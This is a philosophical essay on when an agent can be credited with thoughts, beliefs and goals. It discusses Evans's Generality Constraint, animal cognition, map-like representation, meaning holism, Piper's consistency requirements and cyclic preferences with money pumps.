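Gareth Evans, a former student of Strawson's, made this ability a requirement on thought, which he called the Generality Constraint. Clapp and Duhau, in *Varieties of the generality constraint*, set out his official 1982 statement: someone can think that *a* is *F* only if she could also think that *a* is *G*, for any property *G* she has a concept of. Evans made clear elsewhere that she must also be able to think that *b* is *F*, for any object *b* she can think about. Richard Heck later combined the two requirements, writing that anyone who can think that *a* is *F* and that *b* is *G* can typically also think that *a* is *G*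 and that *b* is *F*.

Suppose that a robot can think that this cup is red and that that bowl is cracked. With two objects and two properties, there are four thoughts:

| | red | cracked |
|---|---|---|
| **this cup** | This cup is red | This cup is cracked |
| **that bowl** | That bowl is red | That bowl is cracked |

The robot already has the top-left and bottom-right thoughts, and the constraint requires it to be capable of the other two, though it need not believe them. For example, it might think that the bowl is red only to reject the idea. Ten object concepts and ten property concepts combine into 100 thoughts. Relations add more thoughts. If an agent can think that John loves Mary, it should also be able to think that Mary loves John, that John loves himself and that Mary loves herself. With ten people, there are 100 such thoughts about who loves whom.

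Evans thought the constraint followed from what it is for a thought to have structure. The thought that the cup is red shares something with the thought that the bowl is red, and something else with the thought that the cup is cracked. Evans explained this in terms of abilities. Someone who thinks that the cup is red exercises an ability to think about that cup and an ability to think of things as red. When she thinks that the bowl is red, she exercises the second ability again, together with an ability to think about the bowl. If the cup were the only thing she could think of as red, there would be no reason to say that she had a separate ability to think of things as red. It would be better to credit her with a single ability to think one undivided thought.

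The two cases would differ in how she learns and forgets. If she had 100 separate abilities, she could lose one and keep the other 99, and she would have to learn ten new thoughts one by one for each new object she met. If she has 20 abilities that combine, she gains ten thoughts at once when she learns to think about a new object, and loses ten if she forgets what it is to be cracked. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made a similar point about language, in a passage that Clapp and Duhau quote. A traveller with a phrase book might learn to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat and have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat.

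Fodor thought that human thoughts happen to recombine in this way, and explained this by supposing that we think in something like sentences, with parts like words. Evans didn't need this hypothesis, because an ability does not have to be a symbol in the head. He claimed that any structured thought must be open to recombination.

One can doubt whether abilities always combine, since many people can both juggle and swim but few can juggle while swimming. Evans could reply that thinking of the bowl as red isn't like doing two things at once, because knowing what it is for something to be red just is knowing what it would be for any given thing to be red. This reply is convincing for cups and bowls, but less so for an agent that thinks about things it sees in one way and things it smells in another, since a grasp of redness may be of little use in thinking about things it smells. *The Generality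 of Particular Thought* (2010) rejects two arguments for a strong version of the constraint and defends a weaker version.

### How many combinations are enough?

Evans conceded that the constraint might be an ideal to which our thoughts only roughly conform. An interpreter then has to decide how much conformity is enough, which is much the same problem that Cherniak's "some but not all" raises. Clapp and Duhau argue that Evans gave a template rather than a principle. To get a definite requirement from it, one has to decide what counts as being able to think something, what counts as thinking it, and how many of the combinations an agent must manage. Human beings fail if all three standards are high, and nearly everything passes if all three are low.

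In an example adapted from John Searle, most people have a good idea of what would make "Obama passed the health care bill" true. They can see that "The health care bill passed Obama" is grammatical, but without any context they could not say what would make it true. If thinking something requires knowing what would make it true, most of us cannot recombine even these few words.

Evans allowed for some failures by requiring that the property be of a suitable category for the object. "Caesar is a prime number" is the stock example of a category mistake, so on Evans's version someone who can think about Caesar and about prime numbers need not be able to think it. Camp (2018), in *Why Maps are Not Propositional*, rejects such restrictions, as she had in earlier work on the constraint, partly because absurd sentences have consequences. If Caesar is a prime number, then a prime number crossed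 the Rubicon, and Caesar has no divisors except himself and one. Listeners rely on consequences like these to understand metaphors such as "Life's but a walking shadow". She sees no good reason to deny that a sentence with such a role has conditions under which it would be true, and it may simply be false.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes* describes competing accounts on which the problem with such sentences lies in their grammar, in their meaning, or only in the oddity of saying them. Camp's view fits best with the last.

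Camp seems to be right that adults who know both concepts can think that Caesar is a prime number. But it doesn't follow that an agent must be able to think such things to have beliefs. A small child who has just learned to count may not understand at all when someone asks whether her dog is an even number, and nobody would conclude that she has no beliefs about the dog.

Still, Camp's strictness has a practical advantage. The category proviso makes it too easy to excuse an animal that never combines two of its concepts, because the animal's defender can always say that the combination would be a category mistake for that animal. Clapp and Duhau similarly argue against Fodor that anyone who wants to set category mistakes aside must be able to define them without relying on which thoughts happen to recombine.

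### Bees and baboons

Evans offered his principle as a constraint on theories of human thought. *Invertebrate Minds* reports that others have used it to test whether a creature has a mind at all, and honeybees are the hardest case. In Peter Carruthers's example, a bee may be able to think that there is nectar 200 metres north of the hive, and that the brood chamber is now above it, but not that there is nectar 200 metres north of the brood chamber. Bees navigate by the sun outside the hive and by gravity and smell in the dark inside it, and they may be unable to combine the two systems in one thought.

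Carruthers concludes that a strong version of the generality constraint would probably rule out thoughts in most or all other animals. He prefers a weaker version, under which each concept need only combine with some of the others. In *Invertebrate concepts confront the generality constraint (and win)*, Carruthers (2009) argues that the well-motivated versions of the constraint support the claim that invertebrates have concepts. Aguilera Dreyse (2011), in *Do honeybees have concepts?*, responds to Carruthers's earlier work by arguing that honeybees do not satisfy the constraint.

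The weaker version is easy to satisfy. A clock that shows the day of the week and the hour combines 31 parts into 168 different displays, but it doesn't think. Even if recombination is necessary for thought, it isn't sufficient, so Carruthers's case has to rest mainly on what else bees do, such as using what they have learned about a flower bed to fly there when the hive needs food.

Clapp and Duhau defend the bee in another way. If it has two systems of representation, each with its own grammar, then a mixture of the two is not a well-formed thought in either, so the bee's inability to think it is not a failure even on the strong version. This defence is too lenient, because if a creature's own grammar determines which combinations count, a creature that thought in unstructured sentences, as if from a mental phrase book, would also pass. Its grammar would allow no combinations that it could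 fail to think. Clapp and Duhau use such a creature against Fodor and Pylyshyn. An interpreter who wants a test that something could fail should count combinations of the objects and properties a creature deals with, however it represents them. By that count, the bee fails the strong version, though only on combinations that mix its two systems.

Baboons recombine more freely, but only within a single subject, social relationships. Researchers played them recordings in which a higher-ranking animal seemed to submit to a lower-ranking one. The baboons paused and looked, "just as you might if you didn't quite believe" it, one of the researchers told Scientific American. They paid more attention to reversals between families than to reversals within a family, so they apparently kept track of both rank and kinship. In a group of 20 females, there are 380 ways for one to outrank another, and a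 baboon surprised by an unfamiliar one has probably not stored each separately.

Seyfarth and Cheney (2008) infer that two supposed novelties of language, the combining of discrete parts and the encoding of propositional information, arose before language, from the need to understand social life. Camp offers a different way to think about such abilities. A family tree is also made of discrete parts and can be extended indefinitely, but two lines that meet in it always mean common ancestry, so it can't be used to record that somebody's aunt is tall. It is simpler to say that a family tree represents in a different way from sentences than to say that it consists of sentences whose users only ever care about descent. If baboons have something like a tree for rank and kinship, that would explain why they recombine information about rank and kinship so well, but it would give no reason to expect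 them to do so on other subjects. The experiment does not settle whether they have such a tree or a language of thought.

### Thinking with maps

Many psychologists think that rats find their way with something like a map in their heads. A map can be accurate or inaccurate, and it rules out some ways the world could be. Its parts can also be recombined. A map-maker with five markers and 20 squares can put any marker on any square, which gives her 100 possible placements. This fully meets Evans's requirement of generality, yet Camp denies that it amounts to predication.

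Camp's opponents include Roberto Casati and Achille Varzi, who treat each region of a map as a name and each colour as a predicate that applies to it. She grants that their theory is largely right about when a map is true, but she thinks it misdescribes how maps work. Predication contributes very little itself, so we can ascribe almost any property to almost anything. Placing a marker on a map, however, always means that a certain thing is at that location. A map can show where the church and the pub are, but without a caption it cannot show that the church is older or that the landlord is in debt.

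She also imagines drawing a plan of the estate she will build if she wins the lottery. She has decided where the pond goes relative to the flower garden, but not where in the world the estate will be. If map regions were names, the plan would be a set of predicates with no subjects. Yet it already rules things out, and she could give it to an architect as an order. Maps also differ from sentences in what a reader can infer from gaps. If a town map marks pubs and shows none by the river, a reader may conclude that there is no pub there, whereas a list of true sentences about pubs elsewhere would leave the question open.

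Strawson's feature-placing sentences have the form "*X* is here". Camp observes that the distinction between individuals and properties matters much less on a map than in language. It mainly affects whether a marker can appear more than once, as a pub marker can but the marker for the town hall can't. An agent that thought only in maps could therefore satisfy the Generality Constraint in its own terms without predicating anything.

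Predication without belief may also be possible. Camp (2009), in *Putting Thoughts to Work*, proposes that a creature can think something only if it can do so independently of any particular stimulus. A frog that represented flies only while one was in view would fail this test. Quilty-Dunn rejects the condition because he thinks concepts are representations of a certain sort and require no particular mental abilities. He argues that when we perceive an object, our perceptual system already represents it in a propositional form, and that such representations develop before a creature can use them in inference. If so, a creature could predicate without ever recombining anything in its reasoning. But by Cherniak's standards, a state that played no part in inference could hardly be a belief.

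### Belief without predication

An agent with only a map in its head could meet the other conditions for having beliefs. A rat that goes to where its map shows food acts in a way that would satisfy its hunger if the map were right, which is roughly what Stalnaker's definition of belief requires. When it takes a new short cut, it draws a useful conclusion. If the map shows its one nest in two places, it can remove the inconsistency by deleting one of the markers. None of this depends on whether its beliefs have subjects and predicates, so an agent's inability to ascribe properties to objects does not show that it has no beliefs.

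If an agent's beliefs combine differently from ours, they might have a different kind of content. Heck argues this way about vision. Suppose we can see that a small connected surface is all one colour, but cannot see, in the same explicit way, that two separate surfaces match. Then visual states do not recombine as beliefs do, and Heck concludes that the two have different kinds of content. Clapp and Duhau answer with two codes for a grid of four squares. The first gives two numbers, column and then row, so swapping them turns the upper left square into the lower right. The second gives a letter for the column and a number for the row, in either order, so swapping them makes no difference. The codes have different grammars but describe the same four squares. So we cannot infer that representations differ in content just because they combine differently.

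This allows an interpreter to ascribe beliefs from behaviour before she knows anything about their format. She will report them in sentences with subjects and predicates, such as "the rat believes that the food is behind the wall", because English has few other ways to report beliefs. The grammar of her report is not evidence that the rat's beliefs have the same structure. She has established only that the rat acts as if some possibilities were real and others were not.

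Behaviour can sometimes also reveal predication, as when the household robot keeps looking for its owner's cup after she has painted it blue. If the robot had lost track of the cup and had only a map, it could not record the new colour, because it would have no location to mark as blue. But a robot that starts looking for a blue cup might merely have swapped one search target for another, so a careful interpreter would try other combinations. She could tell the robot that the missing cup is now cracked, or that the owner painted the bowl instead, and see whether it adjusts its search each time. Evans's table of thoughts is a useful list of combinations to try, even if an agent can have beliefs without managing all of them.

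## How must an agent's concepts fit together?

An agent that could think every thought in Evans's table might still see no connections between them, and so lack conceptual coherence. For example, it might think that the cup is cracked without expecting it to leak. Philosophers disagree about how many connections a concept needs and whether any particular connection is required.

### A cat up a tree

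Norman Malcolm told a story about a dog that chases a cat towards an oak tree. At the last moment the cat swerves and runs up a maple, but the dog does not notice and barks up at the oak. Malcolm thought it natural to say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. In *Rational Animals*, Davidson asks what else the dog would have to believe. He argues that to believe something is a tree, an agent needs many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, need soil and water, have leaves or needles, and burn. No fixed list of beliefs is required, since someone who has never heard that trees burn can still know what a tree is. But if an agent believed none of these things, nor anything like them, we would have no reason to say that its belief was about a tree rather than a post.

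This is a form of holism, the view that a belief has its content only as part of a larger system of beliefs. The system grows quickly, because an agent that believes trees need water must also have some beliefs about water.

Davidson's argument leaves open that the dog has some beliefs about the oak. The dog may believe that the thing in front of it is solid, that cats can climb it, and that a cat that has climbed it may stay up there for a while. These beliefs fall well short of our concept of a tree, so "the dog thinks the cat went up the tree" is only a rough translation of what it thinks. Davidson did conclude that dogs have no beliefs, but he based that conclusion on a further argument that beliefs require language. Roskies rejects that further argument in *Davidson on Believers*.

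"Many beliefs, but no fixed list" gives an interpreter little to check. She would like to know what sort of connections to look for.

### Three demands on a set of concepts

Adrian Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II* (2013), develops a more definite account from ideas in Immanuel Kant. At any moment, an agent is using certain concepts to make sense of what she perceives, thinks about and feels. Piper calls this set of concepts, S, the agent's perspective. It leaves out concepts that she has but is not using, and it includes concepts that she is using without being aware of them. Piper makes three demands on S:

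- (A) The concepts in S are consistent in their application, both individually and with one another.
- (B) Each concept in S either is an instance of another concept in S or has another concept in S as an instance.
- (C) Every particular thing the agent is aware of is an instance of some concept in S.

Clause (A) forbids contradiction, (B) requires a kind of conceptual coherence, and (C) requires predication, meaning that the agent must bring each object under a concept. Piper uses "instance" more loosely than logicians do. A pencil is an instance of a three-dimensional thing, but she also counts being three-dimensional as an instance of having length, because whatever is three-dimensional has length. A logician would say that one concept includes the other.

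Piper calls clause (A) horizontal consistency. It applies to whatever an agent has in mind, even if she isn't claiming anything about it. Piper's examples of what it rules out include a desire for "the martini and not the martini" and an intention to go to the store and not go to the store. This differs from the common muddle of having two intentions, one to go and one not to go, because there is nothing that an agent with the single intention could be intending. Davidson similarly distinguished believing each of two contradictory things from believing both in one thought. Standard logic has no way to negate a name or a noun phrase, so Piper extends the notation to allow "not the martini". She then formulates horizontal consistency as the condition that nothing is both itself and not itself.

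Clauses (B) and (C) make up vertical consistency, which concerns the relation between narrower concepts and the broader ones that apply to the same things. If an agent recognises a pencil as three-dimensional, and recognises that three-dimensional things have length, then she recognises the pencil as having length. Piper notes that a red pencil need not be fashionable just because red is fashionable this year, since plenty of red things, such as fire trucks and blood, are not. Piper also doesn't require the agent to know everything that is true of pencils. The requirement covers only the concepts by which the agent recognises this one.

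Piper derives all this from what it takes to recognise anything. To recognise the pencil as three-dimensional, an agent must be able to tell three-dimensional things from others. Piper argues that this requires a further concept that marks the difference, such as length. To have the concept of length, the agent must be able to tell length from other properties, perhaps by recognising it as something spatiotemporal, and so on to more general concepts. Piper calls this the holistic regress. The need to tell things apart also explains why Piper insists on consistency, since an agent who took the pencil both to have length and to lack it would not have distinguished it from anything.

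### Can an agent meet one requirement without the other?

Piper argues that an agent cannot have horizontal consistency without vertical consistency, or vice versa. Suppose an agent applied a concept without ever contradicting herself, but the concept had no connection to any of her others. Piper says it would not be a concept at all, because it would apply only to the one situation she had invented it for. It would be like a special noise made up for a single event when it happened.

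Her conclusion is plausible, but this argument for it fails because a state can apply to many things without connecting to any other concept. The tomato-sorting machine's "red" state is an example, since its sensor responds to thousands of red tomatoes. A better argument is that an agent learns nothing about a thing by applying an unconnected label to it, so an interpreter has no reason to treat applying the label as more than a reaction.

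Piper also considers an agent whose concepts connect but conflict when applied. The agent might class a thing as both *F* and *G*, even though being *G* implies not being *F*. Piper concludes that the agent would fail to identify the thing and so could not consciously experience it.

Demanding complete consistency is too strong. A child might think that whales are fish because they live in the sea, but also have learned that whales are mammals and that no mammal is a fish. If someone asks her about all this at once, she will be confused about what whales are, but she can still pick out a whale in a picture because her other concepts of it, such as its size and shape, do not conflict. Piper's argument works for an agent whose every description of a thing conflicts with another. It therefore supports requiring a good deal of consistency among the concepts that an agent applies to a thing, but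 not complete consistency.

### Any coherent set will do

Kant thought that experience requires twelve particular concepts, which he called categories. They include substance, causality, possibility and totality. He argued that a perception that did not fit them could not be part of anyone's experience. He took much of the list from Aristotle. Later readers have found it hard to see why a mind must have exactly these twelve, and some, including Strawson, have concluded that the relation between subject and predicate is the most important part of what Kant was looking for.

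Piper goes further, dropping the list and requiring only that the agent's concepts, whatever they are, satisfy (A), (B) and (C). On this view, agents have an innate disposition to organise experience under concepts, but no particular concepts are built in. Her requirements might therefore hold even for people whose language divides up the world so differently from ours that we can hardly understand them. She says that finding the subject-predicate relation in every culture, however much else varied, would support her view.

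In effect, Piper replaces Kant's substantive condition, that a creature have the concept of a cause, with a formal one, that its concepts be consistent and connected. An interpreter could check Piper's condition even for a creature whose concepts were new to her.

The drawback is that very simple devices can satisfy all three clauses. For example, a scanner might label an object "cup" and then always add the label "container". If we are willing to call these labels concepts, the scanner qualifies, because its two concepts do not conflict, one includes the other, and the only object it deals with falls under both. But nobody would credit it with thoughts about cups. The clauses don't cover what an agent does with its concepts. The robot that carries a full cup upright shows more understanding of cups than the scanner, because its concept of a cup affects how it acts.

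### What the formula demands

Piper's formula for vertical consistency is

Fa → [∀x(Fx → Gx) → Ga]

In words, if *a* is *F*, then if everything that is *F* is *G*, *a* is *G*. Read as a statement about the world, this is a truth of logic. It holds for any object and any two properties, whether or not any minds exist, so no agent could break it. Piper notes its similarity to *modus ponens*, the rule that lets us infer *q* from *p* and "if *p* then *q*".

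To say anything about agents, the formula has to concern what they recognise. If *R* stands for "the agent recognises that", the requirement becomes

[R(Fa) and R(∀x(Fx → Gx))] → R(Ga)

An agent can break this rule by recognising that a mushroom is of a certain kind and that all mushrooms of that kind are poisonous, but failing to recognise that this mushroom is poisonous.

The revised rule is a closure condition, like the demand that an agent believe everything that follows from her beliefs. People plainly fail it when it is applied to everything they know. Cherniak's Smith knows that all flames ignite petrol and that his match has a flame, yet he looks into the petrol tank with the lighted match.

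Piper limits S to the concepts in use at the moment, which helps a great deal. Smith isn't using what he knows about flames and petrol, so he does not violate the rule. The limit also keeps the number of conclusions small. An agent thinking about three objects with ten concepts can pair them in only 30 ways, so the rule can never require her to recognise more than 30 things, whereas full deductive closure requires infinitely many. Unfortunately, Piper also wants to extend her requirements to whole sentences, where she says they yield the familiar rules of logic. Sentences joined by "and", "or" and "not" can conflict in ways that nobody has time to check, so the extension brings back the difficulty she had avoided.

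Because of this limit, nothing an agent does will count as breaking the rule unless we can tell which concepts she is using without looking at the conclusions she draws. Suppose someone had both facts about the mushroom in mind and ate it anyway, though she had no wish to be poisoned. A defender of the rule could say that she cannot have been using one of the concepts.

One of Piper's examples shows the danger. A friend she calls Joan was reading in bed in Massachusetts when the bed tipped sharply upwards. Joan said that she "immediately forgot" this, and remembered it only days later, when she heard on a weather report that there had been an earthquake at that moment. Piper rejects Joan's claim that she forgot. She thinks Joan never consciously experienced the tipping, because she had no broader concept available to bring it under. But tipping is a kind of movement, and Joan surely had the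 concept of movement. She seems instead to have lacked an explanation, as she said herself. Her later report fits ordinary forgetting at least as well as it fits Piper's account.

The formula also leaves two gaps. First, an agent who recognised no general connections would satisfy it trivially, because it applies only when she recognises that all *F*s are *G*s. Clause (B) is therefore essential, because it requires some connections to reason with. Second, both requirements apply to only one moment at a time. Piper accepts that almost all of an agent's concepts could change from one moment to the next. If they changed completely every second, the agent might be consistent at each instant yet unable to carry out any plan, and no interpreter could predict what she would do next.

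A more realistic condition, adapted from Cherniak, would require that an agent's concepts have some lasting connections and that she draw some of the consequences that those connections make easy and useful to draw. This is vaguer than Piper's formula, but a finite agent can meet it, and a creature that applied labels without inferring anything from them would fail it.

### Does the chain of concepts ever end?

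If recognising a thing requires a broader concept, and having that concept requires a still broader one, an agent seems to need infinitely many concepts to recognise even a pencil. Kant thought that we reason towards ever broader concepts until we arrive at God, freedom and immortality. Piper agrees that there is a regress but thinks it ends in a more modest concept, that of being an object of my experience, which she calls the self-consciousness property.

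Piper argues that the concept of an event in the world is no broader, because an agent can make sense of events only if they too are objects of her experience. The agent can also think of her experience of the pencil, of her experience of that experience, and so on, but Piper regards this further regress as harmless because each step reuses the same concept. Piper understands experience very broadly. She counts Socrates's death as an object of my experience if I have read about it, and electrons if my theory of them connects with things I can observe.

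She also argues that an agent could not act without this concept. A person who lacked it would regard her desires as forces that came over her, and might mistake her own forgetting for a gap in the history of the world. Everything would seem to happen to her, so she would have no reason to try to change anything.

This answer conflicts with the argument that produced the regress. According to that argument, an agent has a concept only if she can distinguish what falls under it from what does not. But Piper holds that everything an agent conceives of is an object of her experience. Contrasting her own experiences with other people's would not help, because thinking about theirs would make them objects of her experience too. Nothing she can conceive of falls outside the concept at the top of the hierarchy, so by Piper's own test it is hard to see how anyone could have that concept.

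The argument about action is not much stronger. A cat stalking a bird adjusts its approach when the bird moves, and it seems to be acting rather than merely undergoing something. Either the cat lacks the concept of its own experience, so an agent can do without it, or it has the concept only in an implicit sense that amounts to little more than being able to act. Piper allows the concept to be implicit and says that the agent need only be capable of identifying an experience as her own. That fits badly with her definition of S, which includes only concepts the agent is actually using. It also reintroduces one particular concept into an account that was supposed to require no particular concept.

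Her three clauses do not need a highest concept of this kind. Clause (B) requires each concept to connect to either a broader or a narrower one, so the broadest concept in a set can satisfy it by connecting to narrower ones. The regress arises only if we add the claim that we always use a broader concept to tell things apart. That claim is doubtful, because we can tell red from green by looking before we learn what a colour is.

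### Can two agents share a concept?

If a concept depends on its connections to others, then people who make different connections may have different concepts. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore made this into the best-known objection to holism in their 1992 book *Holism*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) sets out the reasoning that they think leads holists into trouble:

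1. Some of the inferences that a person makes with a concept help to determine which concept it is.
2. If some of them do, they all do.
3. So all of them do.

No two people make all the same inferences, so it follows that no two people share a concept. Nobody could change her mind either. If I once thought that dogs make good pets and now deny it, my concepts of a dog and of a pet have changed, so what I now deny is not what I used to believe. Psychology also explains what people do by using generalisations, such as that thirsty people who believe there is a glass of water in front of them will usually try to drink it. These generalisations would be useless if no two people shared a belief.

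The objection also raises a problem for interpretation. An interpreter who reports that the dog thinks the cat is up the tree has to use her own concepts of a cat and a tree. If concepts depended on every belief, her report would be false unless she and the dog agreed about everything.

Fodor and Lepore avoid the conclusion by rejecting step 1, since they think what a concept is about does not depend on its connections to other concepts. The holists they criticise accept both steps. Molecularists, who take a middle position, reject step 2 and hold that only some of a concept's connections determine which concept it is. They seem to need a way to separate these connections from those that merely record what someone happens to believe. For example, being unmarried seems to be part of the concept of a bachelor, but being untidy does not. Quine doubted that anyone could make this distinction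 in a principled way. Yen (2017) argues that a middle position needs a principled distinction. Pacherie, in *Holophobia*, thinks a weaker one is enough, between what a thinker treats as if it were true by definition and what they treat as open to revision.

Davidson's remark that there is no fixed list suggests another way to resist step 2. An agent may need many beliefs about trees without needing any particular one, just as a committee of twelve may need five members present to meet without needing any particular member. Ludwig (1993), in *Is Content Holism Incoherent?*, distinguishes this sort of view from the extreme doctrine that two people can share one thought only if they share every thought. He argues that the extreme doctrine contradicts itself, and he doubts that anyone, including Davidson, has seriously held it.

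The committee comparison explains how two agents can each have a concept of a tree, but it does not show that they have the same one. Two meetings of five members may have no members in common. Likewise, a timber merchant and a child who climbs trees might share almost no beliefs about trees. Piper's account has a similar difficulty because she lets the connections between concepts vary from person to person. Going to the store may count as a tedious errand for one person and an entertaining diversion for another, and she says such differences are one reason people misunderstand each other.

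### Similar concepts, or the same ones?

Many holists reply that concepts need only be similar. My concept of a cat differs from yours, but the two are similar because we both believe that cats are mammals and are usually smaller than dogs. Fodor and Lepore answer that this assumes what it is meant to explain, because we share those beliefs only if we already share the concepts of a mammal and a dog.

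Paul Churchland tried to measure similarity without this assumption, by treating mental states as points in an abstract space and comparing the distances between them. Fodor and Lepore objected that the distances depend on which dimensions the space has, and that two people's spaces may have different dimensions. Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, offer a reply based on computer models of word meaning. These models position each word according to which other words occur near it in a body of text. A word's nearest neighbours matter, but its exact position matters little, since one could rotate the whole space without changing any distances. One can compare lists of neighbours even between spaces with different dimensions.

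To test how stable the lists of nearest neighbours are, they built a model from Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans*, about 522,000 words, and then added a Hemingway story set in a café, under 1,500 words. Stein uses "know" 1,405 times and Hemingway only three times. Every similarity score for "know" changed slightly, but its nearest neighbours stayed the same and in the same order. Stein uses "glass" twice and Hemingway five times, and all its nearest neighbours changed, from words such as "chandeliers" and "prisms" to words such as "saucer" and "waiter".

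A larger model gave similar results. Grindrod and colleagues started with about 143 million words of Wikipedia and added 21 million from an encyclopedia of philosophy. The common word "can" kept the same ten nearest neighbours, and only the last two changed places. Three of the ten nearest neighbours changed for "atomism", which occurs nine times in the Wikipedia sample and 662 times in the encyclopedia.

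These results count against the worry that any change in a connected system must disturb everything else. They help less with working out what two agents share. We can compare the lists because both texts contain the string "waiter", whatever each writer meant by it, but an interpreter has no such list for a dog. The models also show how people use words, which is only indirect evidence of how an agent's beliefs depend on one another.

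Other philosophers reply by looking for something that stays the same while people's beliefs differ. Two-factor theories divide a concept into the inferences a person makes with it, which vary, and the things it refers to, which people can share. The merchant's and the child's concepts, for example, both refer to trees. Fodor and Lepore ask what connects the two factors. If the factors are independent, a concept could have all the usual inferences of "water" and yet refer to the number four.

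Akeel Bilgrami replies that which beliefs matter depends on context. If you ask whether I want sugar in my coffee, only a few beliefs about sugar matter, such as that it is sweet, and we probably share them. But if we are arguing about whether sugar is harmful, the belief that matters most is the one we do not share. Bilgrami sets this disputed belief aside, but then the shared concept leaves out something that explains why you put sugar in your coffee and I refuse it.

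Robert Brandom appeals to the inferences that people ought to make, which are much the same for everyone even when the inferences people actually make differ. I may be wrong about gold's atomic number, but I ought to draw the same conclusions about gold as a chemist does. This approach works well for people who learn their words from one another, but less well for a creature outside such a community.

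The most convincing reply is that a concept can depend on many beliefs without changing whenever one of them changes. Jackman (1999) defends this form of holism in *Moderate Holism and the Instability Thesis*. The winner of an election depends on everybody's vote, but one person can usually change her vote without changing the winner. If concepts depend on beliefs in this way, two people with different beliefs can have exactly the same concept, and a person can change her mind about dogs while still thinking about dogs. Jackman's reply requires an account of how beliefs determine a concept, just as an election requires rules for counting votes. Part of that account can come from what the concept refers to. The robot and its owner can both believe that the cup is red if each applies the concept of a cup to cups and draws enough of the usual conclusions from it, even if only the owner believes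 that the cup once belonged to her grandmother.

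## When does behaviour count as pursuing a goal?

To explain why a robot fetches a red cup from the cupboard, an interpreter must ascribe to the robot a goal as well as the belief that the cup is there, since it could have that belief and never fetch the cup. Goals have their own formal conditions. An agent must take the means it believes its ends require, and its preferences must be consistent enough to guide a choice.

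### Ends and means

Iron filings move towards a magnet, but they do not have the goal of reaching it. William James compared them with Romeo. If we put a card between the filings and the magnet, they stay pressed against the card, whereas Romeo climbs over a wall that separates him from Juliet. He keeps the same goal but tries another way of reaching it when he learns that the direct route is blocked.

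Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2022), in *Abstract rationality*, state a rationality condition for intentions: if you intend *p* and believe that *p* requires *q* as a means, then you intend *q*. Under this condition, a robot that intends to bring the cup and believes it must open the cupboard to do so also intends to open the cupboard. The condition covers intentions rather than desires because an agent can reasonably leave a desire unsatisfied. For example, someone who wants tea but would rather stay in bed can reasonably stay there.

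People often break the rule that an agent must take the means it believes necessary to its ends. Many intend to write a novel, know that they would have to start, and never do. Like Cherniak's general rationality condition, a realistic version of the rule can require only that an agent take some of these means, especially when they are easy and obvious. If it never took any, we would have no reason to say that it had ends.

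### From preferences to numbers

Because desires compete, theorists usually work with preferences, which compare one option with another. An agent's preferences are complete if, for any two options, it either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if, whenever it prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*, it also prefers *a* to *c*. They are acyclic if no chain of preferences leads back to the option it started from. If an agent prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*, but has no view about how *a* compares with *c*, its preferences are acyclic but not transitive.

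If an agent's preferences over a list of options are complete and transitive, we can give each option a number, called its utility, so that the agent always prefers the option with the higher number. For someone who prefers coffee to tea and tea to water, the utilities could be 3, 2 and 1 or 100, 2 and 1, because only their order matters.

Choices between gambles reveal much more. Frank Ramsey described in 1926 how to work out both a person's beliefs and her desires from such choices. Suppose Mia has the preferences just mentioned, and we assign coffee a value of 1 and water a value of 0.

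1. We offer her coffee if a coin lands heads and water if it lands tails, or the reverse. She doesn't mind which. Since she prefers coffee, she must think heads and tails equally likely.
2. Either bet is therefore worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5 to her. If she is indifferent between the bet and a certain cup of tea, tea is worth 0.5.
3. A coin toss between tea and water is then worth 0.25.
4. We offer her coffee if it rains tomorrow and water if it does not. If she finds this exactly as good as the toss between tea and water, she thinks that the probability of rain is 0.25.

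A representation theorem generalises this procedure. Leonard Savage proved one in 1954, showing that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, there are probabilities and utilities for which the agent always prefers the option with the higher expected utility, the average of its possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. Savage's axioms include completeness, transitivity, and a rule that when two options have the same result in some circumstance, that result should not affect the choice between them.

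The theorem seems to give an interpreter everything she wants, but only if the agent meets demanding conditions. Mia would need settled preferences over every possible gamble, including ones nobody would ever offer her. Like deductive closure, this is an ideal no person meets. The procedure also assumes that Mia weighs utilities by probabilities.

### What a cycle costs

The usual argument against cyclic preferences is that people who have them lose money in a series of trades that philosophers call a money pump. Suppose Tom collects prints and prefers print A to print B, B to C, and C to A, each strongly enough to pay $1 to swap. He owns C and has $100. A dealer offers him B for C and $1, then A for B and $1, then C for A and $1. Tom accepts each offer and ends up with the print he started with and $97. After 33 rounds he has $1 left.

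Economists look for such cycles in records of what people buy. In an example from *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026), a consumer buys a different basket of goods on three occasions, each time at different prices. The table shows what each basket would have cost on each occasion, with her actual purchases in bold.

| | Basket 1 | Basket 2 | Basket 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trip | **11** | 8 | 15 |
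| Second trip | 7 | **9** | 8 |
| Third trip | 12 | 13 | **15** |

On the first trip the shopper paid 11 for basket 1 when she could have had basket 2 for 8, so she apparently preferred basket 1. By the same reasoning, she preferred basket 2 to basket 3 on the second trip, and basket 3 to basket 1 on the third. A trader who followed her could have sold her the basket she chose each time and bought the one she passed over. He would have taken 35 and paid 8 + 8 + 12 = 28, making a profit of 7, or 20 per cent of what she spent.

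If an agent's choices cycle, so that it picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, the other party to its trades can drain its money. When the agent trades for someone else, that person bears the loss. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) applies this to AI agents that trade for a user.

None of this shows that cyclic preferences are impossible. Tom might notice what is happening and stop trading, and the shopper's tastes may have changed between trips. Even if they lose money, that doesn't show they lack goals, since many people with bad habits lose money while pursuing clear ones.

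### Can anyone prefer in a circle?

Davidson doubted that we could say clearly what would convince us that a man had cyclic preferences and had not changed his mind. He compared preference with length. If one rod seemed longer than a second, the second longer than a third, and the third longer than the first, we would suspect our measurements or decide that the rods had changed. We would not accept the cycle, because a relation that allowed one would not be length.

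Tom's supposed preferences are cyclic, so for each of the three prints there is another that he prefers. This is odd because the preferences don't indicate which print he will take if the dealer offers him all three at once. An interpreter who ascribes these preferences to him has therefore not said what his goal is.

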